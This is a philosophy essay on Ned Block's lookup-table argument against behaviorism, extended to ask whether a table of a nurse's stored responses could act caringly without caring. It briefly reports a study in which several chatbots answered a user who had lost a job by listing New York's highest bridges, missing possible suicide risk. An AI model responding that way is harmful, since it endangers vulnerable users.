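# Lookup-Table Machines and Caring: Can a System Behave as if It Had Values and Have None?

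## Block's lookup-table machine and the argument against behaviorism

A lookup table is a store of input-output pairs. A system that runs on one responds by finding the input in the table and returning the paired output, without computing a response. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses sensibly on any subject by this method alone, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Later writers called the machine Blockhead. Block's argument is an objection to the view that anything that would behave exactly like an intelligent being in every circumstance must itself be intelligent.

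The same argument can be made about values. People mostly learn what others care about by watching what they do, and someone who acted kindly in every situation, including unforeseen ones, would ordinarily count as kind. But if a lookup table could reproduce an intelligent speaker's conversation, another might reproduce a caring agent's conduct, and a system running on it would do everything that agent does while caring about nothing. Whether such a system would lack values depends largely on why Block's machine lacks intelligence, if it does, and on how well his reasons withstand philosophers' objections.

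### From the Turing test to a definition of intelligence

Block started from a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a computer, and may ask them about anything. The person tries to help the interrogator. The computer is programmed to mislead, and may deny that it is a computer or take a long time over a multiplication and get it wrong. The computer passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which.

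Turing offered this as a criterion of thinking, not a definition. He noted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would give itself away, so a failure proves little. Block's target was a definition that others drew from the test, and the general theory of mind behind it, behaviorism, which holds that having a mental property is nothing more than being disposed or able to behave in certain ways. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) compares this view with functionalism, the theory that largely grew out of it. For a behaviorist such as Gilbert Ryle, saying that someone is in pain is like calling a glass brittle. Brittleness does not cause the glass to break; the word means that the glass breaks easily. A functionalist holds that pain is a real inner state that is caused by injury and causes cries, worry and the wish to be rid of it. Functionalists therefore define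 a mental state by its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, behavior and other mental states, while behaviorists can appeal only to inputs and behavior.

By 1981 philosophers had three standard objections to behaviorism, and Block thought them decisive for belief, desire and pain. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had argued that a desire leads to particular behavior only in combination with other beliefs and desires. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one she is offered only if she recognizes it as ice cream and not, say, axle grease, and has no stronger wish to avoid owing a favor. Hilary Putnam had imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain and never show it, and one can also imagine a perfect pretender who shows every sign of pain and feels none. The third objection was that paralyzed people can be in pain with no disposition to do anything about it.

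Block noticed that intelligence is a harder case for these critics. Their examples show that a being can be intelligent without acting intelligently, but not that a being can respond intelligently to anything whatever without being intelligent. A person who is not in pain can pretend to be, but it is hard to see how a thing with no intelligence could keep pretending to have some through every question anyone might ask it, since the pretense would itself take intelligence.

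Before attacking the behaviorist definition of intelligence, Block revised it to meet the stock objections. If "intelligent" simply meant "passes the Turing test", an intelligent machine could never fail the test by accident. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass fixes that, but the definition still depends on human judges, who may mark down a thinking machine for its machine-like style and are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, two hundred lines of BASIC, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and turning the user's sentences around, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judges and defined conversational intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. This assumes that somebody could say which replies are sensible without already appealing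 to intelligence, which Block called an enormous concession to behaviorism.

The last repair replaced "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition specifies what a system would do given an input (if *i*, then *o*). A capacity also specifies the system's internal condition (if *s* and *i*, then *o*), where *s* might include working hands, or the view that answering is worthwhile. A paralyzed philosopher and a machine that thinks it prudent to play dumb have no disposition to answer questions, but both have the capacity. Block called the result the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. A strict behaviorist might complain that it already depends too much on what goes on inside, but Block accepted this because he meant to show that even so generous a version fails.

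### How the machine works

English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many of them in an hour. The strings of sentences that could make up an hour-long conversation test therefore form a finite set, which Block roughly estimates to have 10^1500 members. Block calls a string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which one party, say the one who types the even-numbered sentences, always makes a reasonable contribution. The standard is loose, so nonsense counts as a reasonable reply to a request for nonsense. A very large, clever and well-funded team could in principle write down all the sensible strings.

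Compiling the list takes imagination and judgment, but the machine uses neither when it answers. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds every string that begins with A, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

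Block also gave a tidier version, structured as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each sentence the interrogator might open with. Under each reply, they add a branch for everything the interrogator might type next, with one reply on each branch. To write convincing replies, they would have to imagine a specific person with a specific history. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has put her in front of a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions for a while.

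McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the tree amounts to an ordinary table. Since each branch has a single reply, everything the interrogator has typed so far is enough to fix what comes next. A toy version might allow two opening remarks and two follow-ups to each, in a conversation of two exchanges:

| Everything the interrogator has typed so far | Stored reply |
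|---|---|
| Do you like gardening? | I did, until the slugs came. |
| Do you like gardening? / What did you do about them? | Beer in a saucer. They drown happy. |
| Do you like gardening? / Let's talk about music. | If you must. I only know hymns. |
| What is 347 plus 702? | 1,049, but I had to find a pencil. |
| What is 347 plus 702? / Are you sure? | No. Shall I do it again? |
| What is 347 plus 702? / Let's talk about music. | Gladly. I never liked sums. |

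The remark about music appears twice with different replies because the machine looks up each reply using the whole history of the conversation. This lets it seem to remember what someone told it a minute ago. It does no arithmetic; the sum is also a stored sentence. McDermott points out that the table must store the timing of each reply along with its words, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He also notes that the trick requires a time limit fixed in advance and judges who cannot compare their conversations, since every conversation uses the same table.

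Before Block, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked in 1956 that a machine with a complete "dictionary" of replies to all possible inputs would satisfy Turing's test, which they read as a definition of thinking, without matching the usual idea of thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking must involve how the machine arrives at its responses. Block sketched a version of the machine in 1978 and later turned their remark into an argument against behaviorism.

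### The argument and what it establishes

The argument against the behaviorist definition has four premises and a conclusion.

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is true, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types is intelligent.
2. A machine that replies by searching a stored list of sensible strings is logically possible: there is no contradiction in the idea.
3. Such a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
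4. Such a machine is not intelligent. In Block's words it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly does not suffice for intelligence, and the neo-Turing Test conception is false.

Only the claim that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster depends on a judgment readers must make for themselves. Block supports it by observing that any wit the machine displays came from its programmers, but the judgment is about how little the machine does between question and answer.

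Block then argues for a thesis he calls psychologism, that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the character of the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behavior, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. The machine as first described does not establish this, because nobody has shown that it matches any particular intelligent being reply for reply. Block acknowledges this and supposes that the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. Bertha and the table are then behaviorally equivalent, meaning that they give the same response to every possible input, not just the ones someone has tried. Bertha thinks and the table does not, so if their behavior really is the same, the difference must lie in how they produce it.

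Block's machine also avoids the difficulty that defeated the earlier critics of behaviorism. The usual perfect pretender is an agent with motives of its own, such as an overwhelming wish to seem hurt, and an agent that wishes to seem intelligent already has some thought or reason. Block's machine has no wishes and contains no mind that does the pretending, so there is no need to explain how a mindless thing could be clever enough to pretend.

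A common worry about psychologism is that it must be chauvinistic, since it seems to make human inner workings the standard for all minds. Block replies with a thought experiment. Suppose that people meet Martians who behave just as humans do, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists of both species then find that the underlying mechanisms differ throughout, as if two engineering teams had solved the same problem differently. One team's machine might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for instance, while the other's might first translate the sentences into an artificial logical language. Nobody should conclude from this difference that the Martians lack intelligence, and psychologism doesn't require that conclusion. It claims only that not every kind of processing can produce intelligent behavior. One can hold that a search through stored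 replies is the wrong kind of process and still accept many others.

Most functionalists could accept Block's verdict on the machine, since nothing inside a lookup table plays the causal role of a belief or a desire. He had also objected to functionalism itself, by imagining a robot whose inner states mirror a person's but which is run by a crowd of tiny people following instructions. Defenders of functionalism could reply that inner differences don't affect whether something has a mind if they never affect its actual or possible behavior. If psychologism is true, that reply fails, though functionalists may have others.

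Because conversation by teletype is only a small part of behavior, Block extends the argument to a whole robot. The machine needs a finite list of possible inputs, but sight and touch seem to vary continuously. Block answers that an intelligent being could have coarse-grained senses. If a surface over the sense organs rounded a stimulus of .111… units to .11, and the rounding were fine enough, it would make no difference to thought or behavior. Or suppose that Martian eyes work like film cameras and pass on a series of black-and-white dot pictures. There are finitely many such pictures of a given grain, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response for each. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation while looking up each of its movements in a table.

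### Size and test length

The table could not physically exist, so critics have asked why it matters. Block replies that the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. Likewise, a logically possible married bachelor would refute the definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man, even if he were physically impossible.

That reply works against a behaviorist definition of intelligence but has less force against a behavioral test for it. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland argues that Turing claimed only that whatever plays the game well does in fact think, in the actual world, where nobody can store or search an astronomically large table. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence.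 But he argues that, given very weak assumptions about what could physically exist, a pass gives statistical proof that the machine has a general capacity and did not rely on brute storage. Both arguments are compatible with Block's, because his machine refutes the behaviorist definition but leaves open how strong behavior is as evidence about the things we actually encounter.

Another objection is that the machine is built for a one-hour test and would run out of strings in a test of unknown or unlimited length. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could get through a ninety-year Turing test and none could get through a five-hundred-year one, so a definition that demands success at any length would exclude humans.

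The critic can fall back on an idealization. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky hold that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, if one sets aside boredom, distraction, limited memory and death. Similarly, people could converse indefinitely and the table could not. Block agrees, but stating the idealization requires talking about language-processing mechanisms, the memory that serves them and the motives that direct them, which a behaviorist is not entitled to invoke. Setting aside only death does not help. If humans cannot erase old memories, they too will run out of conversation once their memory is full. And if human memory reaches back only two hundred years, a table whose conversations repeat after a thousand years would never seem repetitive to a human partner. There is still a real difference between a person and a table, but it is a difference in mechanisms, as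 Block argues.

### Whether the machine is really unintelligent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds perhaps only two ways to save the idea that passing the test logically guarantees intelligence: deny that Block's machine is possible, or say that it is intelligent after all. The entry does not dismiss the second option, because the machine does process information, though perhaps inefficiently, and that together with its behavior might earn it some level of intelligence. McDermott rejects Block's argument but concedes that almost everyone who hears it agrees with the conclusion. This agreement is evidence about how people use the word "intelligent", and Block has been accused of simply changing that use.

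One objection is that Block seems to be changing the meaning of "intelligence", because people ordinarily judge it by what goes in and what comes out, and he adds a condition on what happens in between. He replies with a chess story that, he was told, is true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, one as black and one as white. He copies the first grandmaster's move onto the second board, waits for the second grandmaster's answer, plays that on the first board, and so on. Anyone watching a single board would take Jones for a genius and would change her mind on learning the method, but she would not say that the word had changed its meaning. Ordinary speakers already accept that performance can mislead, and they already count facts about how someone produced it as reasons to stop calling that person intelligent.

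Jones's moves echo other people's, but Block adds in a footnote that the machine's lack of intelligence does not depend on echoing. It would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had assembled it without an author, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Block says it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and he admits that he cannot say much more about this richness. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of "life" because it covers paper clips, but has no better definition ready. That is fair for a refutation, but anyone who wants to apply the argument to a new case still lacks a rule for deciding how much processing is enough.

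A more personal challenge is to ask what Block would say if human brains, his own included, turned out to work by searching stored strings. He compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist can admit that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans in fact use. If so, Block's position commits him to the empirical claim that humans do not work like his machine, and he is happy to make it. He remarks that a critic will easily come up with responses to his arguments, and that it is absurd to suppose someone long ago recorded both Block's words and a response to them and inserted both in the critic's brain. The evidence from cognitive psychology, though crude, is also overwhelmingly against the idea.

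### Dennett's amendment

Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, raised the objection closest to how computer scientists think. The work in a search problem tends to grow exponentially. If each further step multiplies the work by ten, three more steps multiply it by a thousand. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. The definition could therefore say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block's machine fails this added condition, so the definition seems safe from his counterexample.

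The strongest of Block's replies is that anyone who adds the condition has already accepted psychologism. How a system avoids explosive search is a fact about its internal processing, so the amended definition no longer rests on behavior alone.

Block also poses a dilemma about the word "avoid". If it means postponing the explosion long enough for practical purposes, some variant of the machine may qualify. Programmers could restrict the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, use the tree to reduce duplication, and add a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, and the result might last through a test of reasonable length. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, because human brains, like many programs, may succeed only by postponing it.

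The dilemma holds only if the condition is all-or-nothing, and later writers have loosened it. Shieber observes that the explosion in Block's machine is in the size of the store, not the search time, and he reads the amendment as a ban on memorization. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns a related idea into a score. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log₂ *m* divided by *mb*. Doubling the number of entries adds only 1 to the numerator and doubles the denominator, so the score approaches zero as the table grows, however convincing its output. Such a scale can rank a table far below a person without settling exactly where intelligence begins. But it measures what is inside the system, so Block's point about capitulation still applies.

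Block's remaining objection is that the amendment is ad hoc and will not rule out other counterexamples. He imagines a computer that holds the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body and calculates, from the light that reaches the eyes, how the fingers will move on the keys. A longer conversation need not require a larger machine, because the machine solves the same equations over and over. Block suggests that it would be "computing elementary particle trajectories" and not doing philosophy, even if its typed answers were excellent philosophy. He suggests the same about machines that calculate from a theory of the person's neurons or from a theory of the person's psychology.

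Block's case is much weaker here. The simulators do an enormous amount of structured processing between input and output, so he can't appeal to the intuition that almost nothing is going on, as he could with the table. He claimed only that they are "arguably" unintelligent and sketched part of an argument. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the passage goes too far. The amended definition fails only if the simulators are unintelligent, a claim Block came to doubt.

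### Processing or linguistic behavior

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner workings. He compares its answers to the romantic verses of a suitor who recites what someone else whispers to him. He argues that the example supports a version of behaviorism rather than refuting it, and borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that, so far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

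Ben-Yami's objection is awkward for Block because Ben-Yami accepts his verdict on the machine and disputes only the explanation. But the objection has an obvious difficulty, since the machine is built to reply as Aunt Bertha would to every possible input, and so no transcript could reveal the fault. Ben-Yami's behaviorist must therefore count more as behavior than which words follow which. For instance, it might be part of the linguistic behavior that somebody settled the replies before the conversation began, as it is with the suitor and his prompter. Block would say that this concerns how the replies are produced. To that extent the two disagree about where behavior stops and its causes begin, but they agree that a complete list of a system's responses to every input would not settle whether it is intelligent.

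## The argument restated for caring

Behaviorism about caring is the view that to care about someone is to be able to act as a caring agent would in any situation. The view has some support, because people usually judge whether a person cares by that person's behavior.

The word "able" causes a difficulty for caring that it did not cause for intelligence. Block preferred capacities to dispositions because a clever person who plays dumb still has the capacity to reply sensibly. But a loan shark who does not care about his debtors still has the capacity to be tender with them, in the sense that he would be if he came to love them. Block mentions a related problem in a footnote, where surgeons in some other possible world have given Jimmy Carter a womb, which does not give the actual Carter the capacity to bear children. So a theory of capacities has to limit the internal changes it allows.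 It can allow a change of motive for intelligence but not for caring, because the motive is what is in dispute. Behaviorists about caring should therefore say that a system cares about a person if, with its body or machinery in working order and nothing else about it changed, it would do what a caring agent would do in every situation.

### The caring table

Block's programmers took Aunt Bertha as their model. Suppose another team chooses Nora, a retired nurse who is kind, observant and hard to shock. From a complete theory of her psychology, they work out what she would do in every possible situation, and they store one response for each possible history of inputs. The result is a caring table, a version of Block's machine whose stored responses are those a caring agent would give. Using a specific person helps because caring people express the same concern differently, some briskly and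 some softly. It also means the programmers don't have to define a caring response, since they only need to know what Nora would do.

A real exchange shows what the table has to get right. Nick Haber, a Stanford computer scientist who co-led a study of how chatbots respond to people in distress, told Undark (2025) about a message his team sent during a therapeutic conversation. The user said they had just lost their job and asked where the nearest high bridges in New York City were. Several models said they were sorry about the job and then listed bridges. On WNYC's *The Future of Using AI for Therapy*, the host read out a similar reply from ChatGPT and remarked that it had missed a connection a person would probably have made.

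Nora would make the connection. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia who tests chatbots with messages that show signs of delusion, told Columbia Magazine that in such a case the chatbot should gently pause, explain that it is not a person or a therapist, and direct the user to a hotline. The team might store something similar for the man who asks about bridges:

| Everything the user has typed so far | Stored reply |
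|---|---|
| I just lost my job. Which bridges in New York are the highest? | I'm so sorry about the job. Before we talk about bridges, are you thinking of hurting yourself? |
| The same / No, I photograph them. At least now I'll have time. | Good. I had to ask. Do you like to shoot from the shore or from a boat? |
| The same / I don't know. Maybe. | I'm glad you told me. I'm a machine and not a counselor, and I'd like you to talk to a person tonight. Here is the crisis line. Is anyone with you? |
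| I'm surveying bridges for the city. Which are the highest? | A list of bridges, with a question about which measurement the survey uses. |

The question about self-harm comes before the list in the first row and doesn't appear in the last row, because Nora would treat the two people that way. The table contains the sentences that her worry about the first man, and her relief when he turns out to be a photographer, would have produced, but not the worry or relief themselves.

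The crisis line might change its number after the programmers finish. Block faced the same objection, that his machine would have no information about recent events. He answered that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news, that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe, and that they could update the machine from time to time. The same answer applies to caring, since a kind person just back from a desert island would not know the number either and would find some other way to help.

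Programs have been able to give stored expressions of sympathy, on a very small scale, for sixty years. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) describes Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program whose key words included "depressed" and "unhappy". When a user typed one of these words, the program replied that it was sorry to hear it. Nobody who has read its code thinks it was sorry. The caring table's lack of feeling would be far harder to detect from its replies, but it would produce its condolences in much the same way.

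### Four steps and their critics

The argument runs parallel to Block's.

1. The caring table gives the response that Nora, a caring agent, would give in every possible situation.
2. The caring table does not care about anyone.
3. So matching a caring agent's behavior in every possible situation is not enough for caring, and behaviorism about caring is false.
4. So two systems can be alike in all their actual and possible behavior and differ in whether they care, because of how the behavior is produced. This is psychologism about caring.

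A critic can deny the first premise by borrowing from Ben-Yami, who argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behavior. On this view, the caring table never comforts anybody. It produces the words that comforting people use, so its behavior doesn't match Nora's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes an older distinction between movements and actions. D. W. Hamlyn pointed out in 1953 that posting a letter is not any fixed series of movements, and that people learn to interpret many different movements as meeting a rough standard for posting a letter. Comforting is even less tied to particular movements. If "behavior" means sounds and movements, the first premise is true by construction. If it means actions, and nothing counts as comforting unless it is done out of concern, the premise is false, but the behaviorist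 has then used caring to define caring.

Most critics will dispute the second premise. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of its behavior assigns to it. The best interpretation of the table's behavior is presumably the one that fits Nora. A related objection is that a record of what a system would do in every situation settles what it values. Others might say that there is real caring behind the table's replies, but that it belongs to the people who wrote them.

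Getting from the third step to the fourth requires assuming that Nora cares and the table does not because they process information differently. The difference might lie in something else, such as feeling. Bonard considers a grieving person who talks to a friend. It may not be enough that the friend believes they are grieving and knows why, because they want the friend to understand how the grief feels, and for that the friend may have to be capable of feeling. If caring also requires feeling, then Nora cares and the table does not because she feels something. That supports psychologism about caring only if feeling itself depends on how a system processes information, as many philosophers of mind think and some deny. The third step refutes the behaviorist whether or not feeling depends on processing.

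Two more objections are compatible with all four steps of the argument. One is that nobody could ever build so large a table, and the other is that today's language models compute their replies instead of looking them up. People who raise these objections can accept psychologism about caring and still deny that we can learn much about actual machines from the table.

### Desire was already a problem for behaviorists

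Block gives a reason to think that restating the argument for caring is unnecessary. If caring about someone involves wanting things to go well for them, then the objections he thought decisive against behaviorism about desire had already refuted behaviorism about caring before he invented his machine. In a footnote, he adds that it is odd to be a behaviorist about intelligence but not about desire. He thought computer scientists had not noticed this because they wanted to make machines that could reason and solve problems, not machines that believe, desire or feel.

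Block considers the most influential of those objections to be Chisholm and Geach's, that what a desire leads someone to do depends on their other mental states. Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) illustrates the problem by trying to define an expectation without mental terms. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviorist might say that Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfill and failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones could meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so the definition must add that he recognizes her. He could also mistake the railroad station for the bus terminal and be surprised to meet her there, so the definition must say where he thinks he is. And he may not be disappointed at missing her unless he was looking for her and had nothing more pressing on his mind. Each addition uses a mental term,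 which the definition was supposed to avoid. Chisholm allowed that the simplest expectations of infants and animals might be definable without such terms.

Nora's response to the man who asks about bridges also depends on what she believes. If she suspects he is in despair, her concern for him leads her to ask whether he is safe, and if she believes he is a surveyor, the same concern leads her to send the list. A devoted but obtuse friend would send the list too, so the failures Haber described are not good evidence that chatbots are indifferent to their users. A model might list bridges because it has not connected the two halves of the message, and a single reply doesn't show whether it failed to understand or failed to care.

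Behaviorists can answer this objection, though. Ryle had already allowed that a mental state such as a belief shows itself in indefinitely many ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a behaviorist can concede that mental states have to be defined together and still refuse to add any condition about inner workings. Nora's caring, her suspicions and her other wishes would then be aspects of one enormous pattern in what she would do. The entry considers this more modest behaviorism defensible but says many philosophers find it too boring to pursue.

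The caring table is an objection to the boring version. It reproduces Nora's whole pattern of behavior, including everything she would do if she had seen or heard something different, so the objection applies even though no single desire comes with its own list of acts. If the table cares about nothing, the whole pattern is not enough for caring either.

### The pretender and the table

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) describes "super-spartans" who admit to agony only in pleasant, well-modulated voices. In a further story, which the University of Notre Dame's *Some objections to behaviorism* reproduces, their descendants pretend not to know what pain is. We can imagine a community that treats affection the same way. Its members would care about one another but never show it, so caring behavior is not necessary for caring.

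Putnam's explanation of why such cases are possible also bears on the caring table. When doctors found the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the textbook symptoms had never had the disease. This did not change the meaning of "polio," which had always meant something like the disease normally responsible for those symptoms. Putnam thought pain is related to wincing in the same way. It normally causes the behavior, and a cause is not a construction out of its effects. If caring is what normally causes steady kindness, the table is like a patient who has every symptom but not the virus. However, Putnam noted that a definition of this kind leaves open whether the symptoms have one cause or several. A critic could say that looking up Nora's responses is another way of caring, and the meaning of the word alone does not settle whether it is.

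The reverse of a super-spartan is the perfect pretender, who lacks the mental state but has a motive for acting as if he had it. For caring, we can compare Nora with a second nurse, Carl, who looks after a rich patient because he hopes to inherit her money. Carl brings her soup, sits up with her at night and remembers her sister's birthday.

Carl behaves well without caring, but he is a weak counterexample to behaviorism, which concerns behavior in every possible situation. In some of these situations, the patient is unconscious, nobody else will ever know what he does, and she has already cut him out of the will. If Carl then goes home, his behavior doesn't match Nora's. If he stays, and would stay in any other situation one could describe, his motive can't be the money. One could stipulate, as Block does for pain, that Carl gives infinite weight to seeming to care. But a man who would sit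 up all night in an empty house with a woman who can do nothing for him begins to look like a man who cares about her. Pretending to be in pain doesn't raise this difficulty, because groaning doesn't put someone in pain, however consistently he does it.

The caring table has no motive, because a machine of this kind, in the words of Block's footnote, "has no mental states, and hence no groups of mental states either." Carl would rather be somewhere else, but the table has no preference about where it is. It doesn't deceive anyone in the way Carl does, and no offer could tempt it to stop. It also has no reason of its own to be kind, and if a programmer stored a cruel reply by mistake, nothing in the table would prevent it from giving that reply.

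### Two routes to the second premise

One argument that the table does not care starts from its lack of intelligence, by which Block means thought or reason. Caring about a man requires at least some grasp that he exists and that things can go well or badly for him, and a system with no thoughts has no grasp of anything. This argument is open to every dispute about Block's original verdict. Anyone who thinks the table has a little intelligence, because it processes some information, can reject the argument.

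The alternative is to say directly that the table lacks caring, and would lack it however intelligent it was. Nothing that happens between the man's message and the reply is concerned with his welfare. The two arguments are hard to compare in the case of the caring table, because it lacks both intelligence and caring. Block comes close to separating the two when he imagines someone who understands only English and memorizes a set of replies in Chinese. This person has a mind. If the replies were translations of Nora's, he could console a Chinese widow tactfully without knowing that anyone had died. He might be a kind man, but his kindness would not explain what he said to her.

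The mixed machine extends the argument. This invented case does not come from Block or his critics. Suppose a machine runs the pharmacy and the night schedule of a small hospital. It learns, plans and solves problems as well as any person, by whatever processes intelligence requires. It also contains a caring table. Whenever Nora's concern for somebody would have made a difference to what she did, a switch cuts off the reasoning and the machine gives the stored response. The man types his message about the job and the bridges. The reasoning part correctly infers that he may be about to kill himself, but the inference has no effect on the reply. The machine sends him Nora's stored question. If an engineer had deleted that entry an hour earlier, the machine would have inferred the same thing and sent him the list.

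The mixed machine is intelligent by stipulation, so if it fails to care, that is not because it cannot think. It still does not seem to care about the man, since its knowledge that he is in danger makes no difference to what it does. This is a reason to think that the direct route works, and that the caring table would not care even if Block were wrong to deny that it is intelligent.

The case is not clear-cut, because almost anything a hospital does affects somebody. The switch would be on most of the time, leaving the reasoning part little to do except arithmetic and chess, like Block's paralyzed thinkers, who keep their intelligence but cannot use it. People also act kindly without thinking, as when a mother grabs a child at the curb. The difference, if there is one, must be that what the mother knows about the child normally shapes what she does, even if it played no part in that second.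 A small change of design also makes the verdict doubtful. Suppose the table stores aims instead of finished responses, so that the entry for the man reads "see that he is not alone tonight" and the machine uses all its intelligence to bring this about. It finds his sister's number, persuades her to drive over and checks that she has arrived. It now aims at his welfare and acts on what it knows about him. The aim came from a table, but Nora's aims also came from somewhere. Theories of desire and caring give different answers about whether this machine cares.

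### What a merely possible machine can refute

The caring table would be too large to exist physically. But behaviorism about caring is a claim about what caring is, namely that to care is to behave in a caring way. A single possible case of the behavior without the caring refutes it, even a case that physics rules out. People often use the same words for a different claim, that in systems anyone can build, dependable kindness comes from caring. Someone can believe this and still agree that the table, if it existed, would be kind without caring.

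Block considers the corresponding claim about intelligence, that by natural law things have the capacity for sensible replies exactly when they are intelligent. If this is true, he argues, then either the connection is a basic law with no further explanation, or some mechanism explains it, or intelligence and the capacity are the same thing. He thinks the connection is obviously not a basic law, and his machine rules out the identity, so there must be a mechanism. Perhaps intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and creatures with that structure can reply sensibly. In that case, he says, we should identify intelligence with the structure and not with the capacity.

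If we replace intelligence with caring, the empirical claim fits psychologism well. Suppose that every dependably kind creature does care about others. The likely explanation is that some inner organization, such as keeping track of how others are faring and acting to improve it, produces the kindness, and that nothing else that could exist produces it as reliably. Caring would then be that organization, and kind behavior would be very good evidence of it, as a fever and a stiff neck can be good evidence of a disease.

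Block also argues that his definition cannot be a law of psychology. His machine may break the laws of physics, which limit how much information fits into a given space, but it need not break any law of human psychology. People just like us could live alongside it in a universe with different physics. This argument has no force against the empirical claim about caring, because that claim is restricted from the start to systems that someone could build in this universe.

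Refuting the empirical claim would require an actual system, or at least a buildable one, that is dependably kind by some means other than caring. Carl qualifies if "dependably" means "through one winter on a quiet ward", but not if it also covers situations in which kindness gains him nothing. A stricter standard excludes more pretenders, but it is also harder to check that a system meets it, because the caring act in an unusual situation may be one that no tester has thought of. Haber's bridge message was a test of this kind, and several chatbots offered sympathy but failed it.

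Bonard gives his own version of Block's example, a robot whose table contains everything that a person called Val would say. He accepts that the robot has no intelligence and that it would pass the standard test of whether a subject understands that other people can hold false beliefs. He still concludes that researchers can use behavioral tests as evidence about inner processes, without supposing that behavior is all there is to a mind. The tests can be much more detailed than a comparison of questions with answers. They can include response times, the effects of damage to particular parts, and what happens inside the system between receiving a sound and producing a sentence. The robot and Val would differ in that internal processing, as would Nora and the caring table. Nora and the mixed machine would also differ once somebody started deleting entries.

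## What a lookup table lacks on different accounts of caring

Deleting one entry would make the mixed machine send a list of bridges to a man it knows is in danger. Nora could not lose her concern for him that way. If she forgot the words she had meant to use, she would find others. Several theories of desire explain this difference by what a desire does inside the person who has it. These theories offer a way to check the premise that the caring table cares about nothing. So far, that premise rests mainly on people's intuitions when they hear the machine described.

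These theories bear on caring because caring about someone requires at least wanting things to go well for them, for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes intrinsic desires, for things people want for themselves, from instrumental desires, for things they want as a means to something else. Carl wants his patient to be comfortable because that may keep him in her will, so his desire is instrumental. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep worrying. Bennett Helm's *Personal Love and Intimacy* makes a related objection to the theory that love is a kind of union, which is that a lover who simply adopts the beloved's interests as his own does not care about them for the beloved's sake. The caring table would need at least an intrinsic desire for somebody's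 welfare.

### Wanting something and finding a way to it

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is action-based. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. On that theory the table does want the man to be safe, because it is disposed to do whatever Nora would do to keep him safe. But the theory also gives people desires they don't have. For example, it implies that someone who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recalls Warren Quinn's similar case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it, can give no reason for it, and does not seem to want to do it. The table has far more dispositions than Radioman, and more useful ones, but no more reason for any of them.

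The usual repair is to add belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that characterizes desire by its role alongside belief in generating action, not by any particular feeling. This functional account explains how people find new means when something blocks the old ones. Suppose Nora wants the man to have company tonight. She believes that his sister lives nearby, so she suggests calling her. The sister doesn't answer, but Nora learns that he gets on with a neighbor and suggests knocking on the neighbor's door. Her desire stays the same while her beliefs and actions change.

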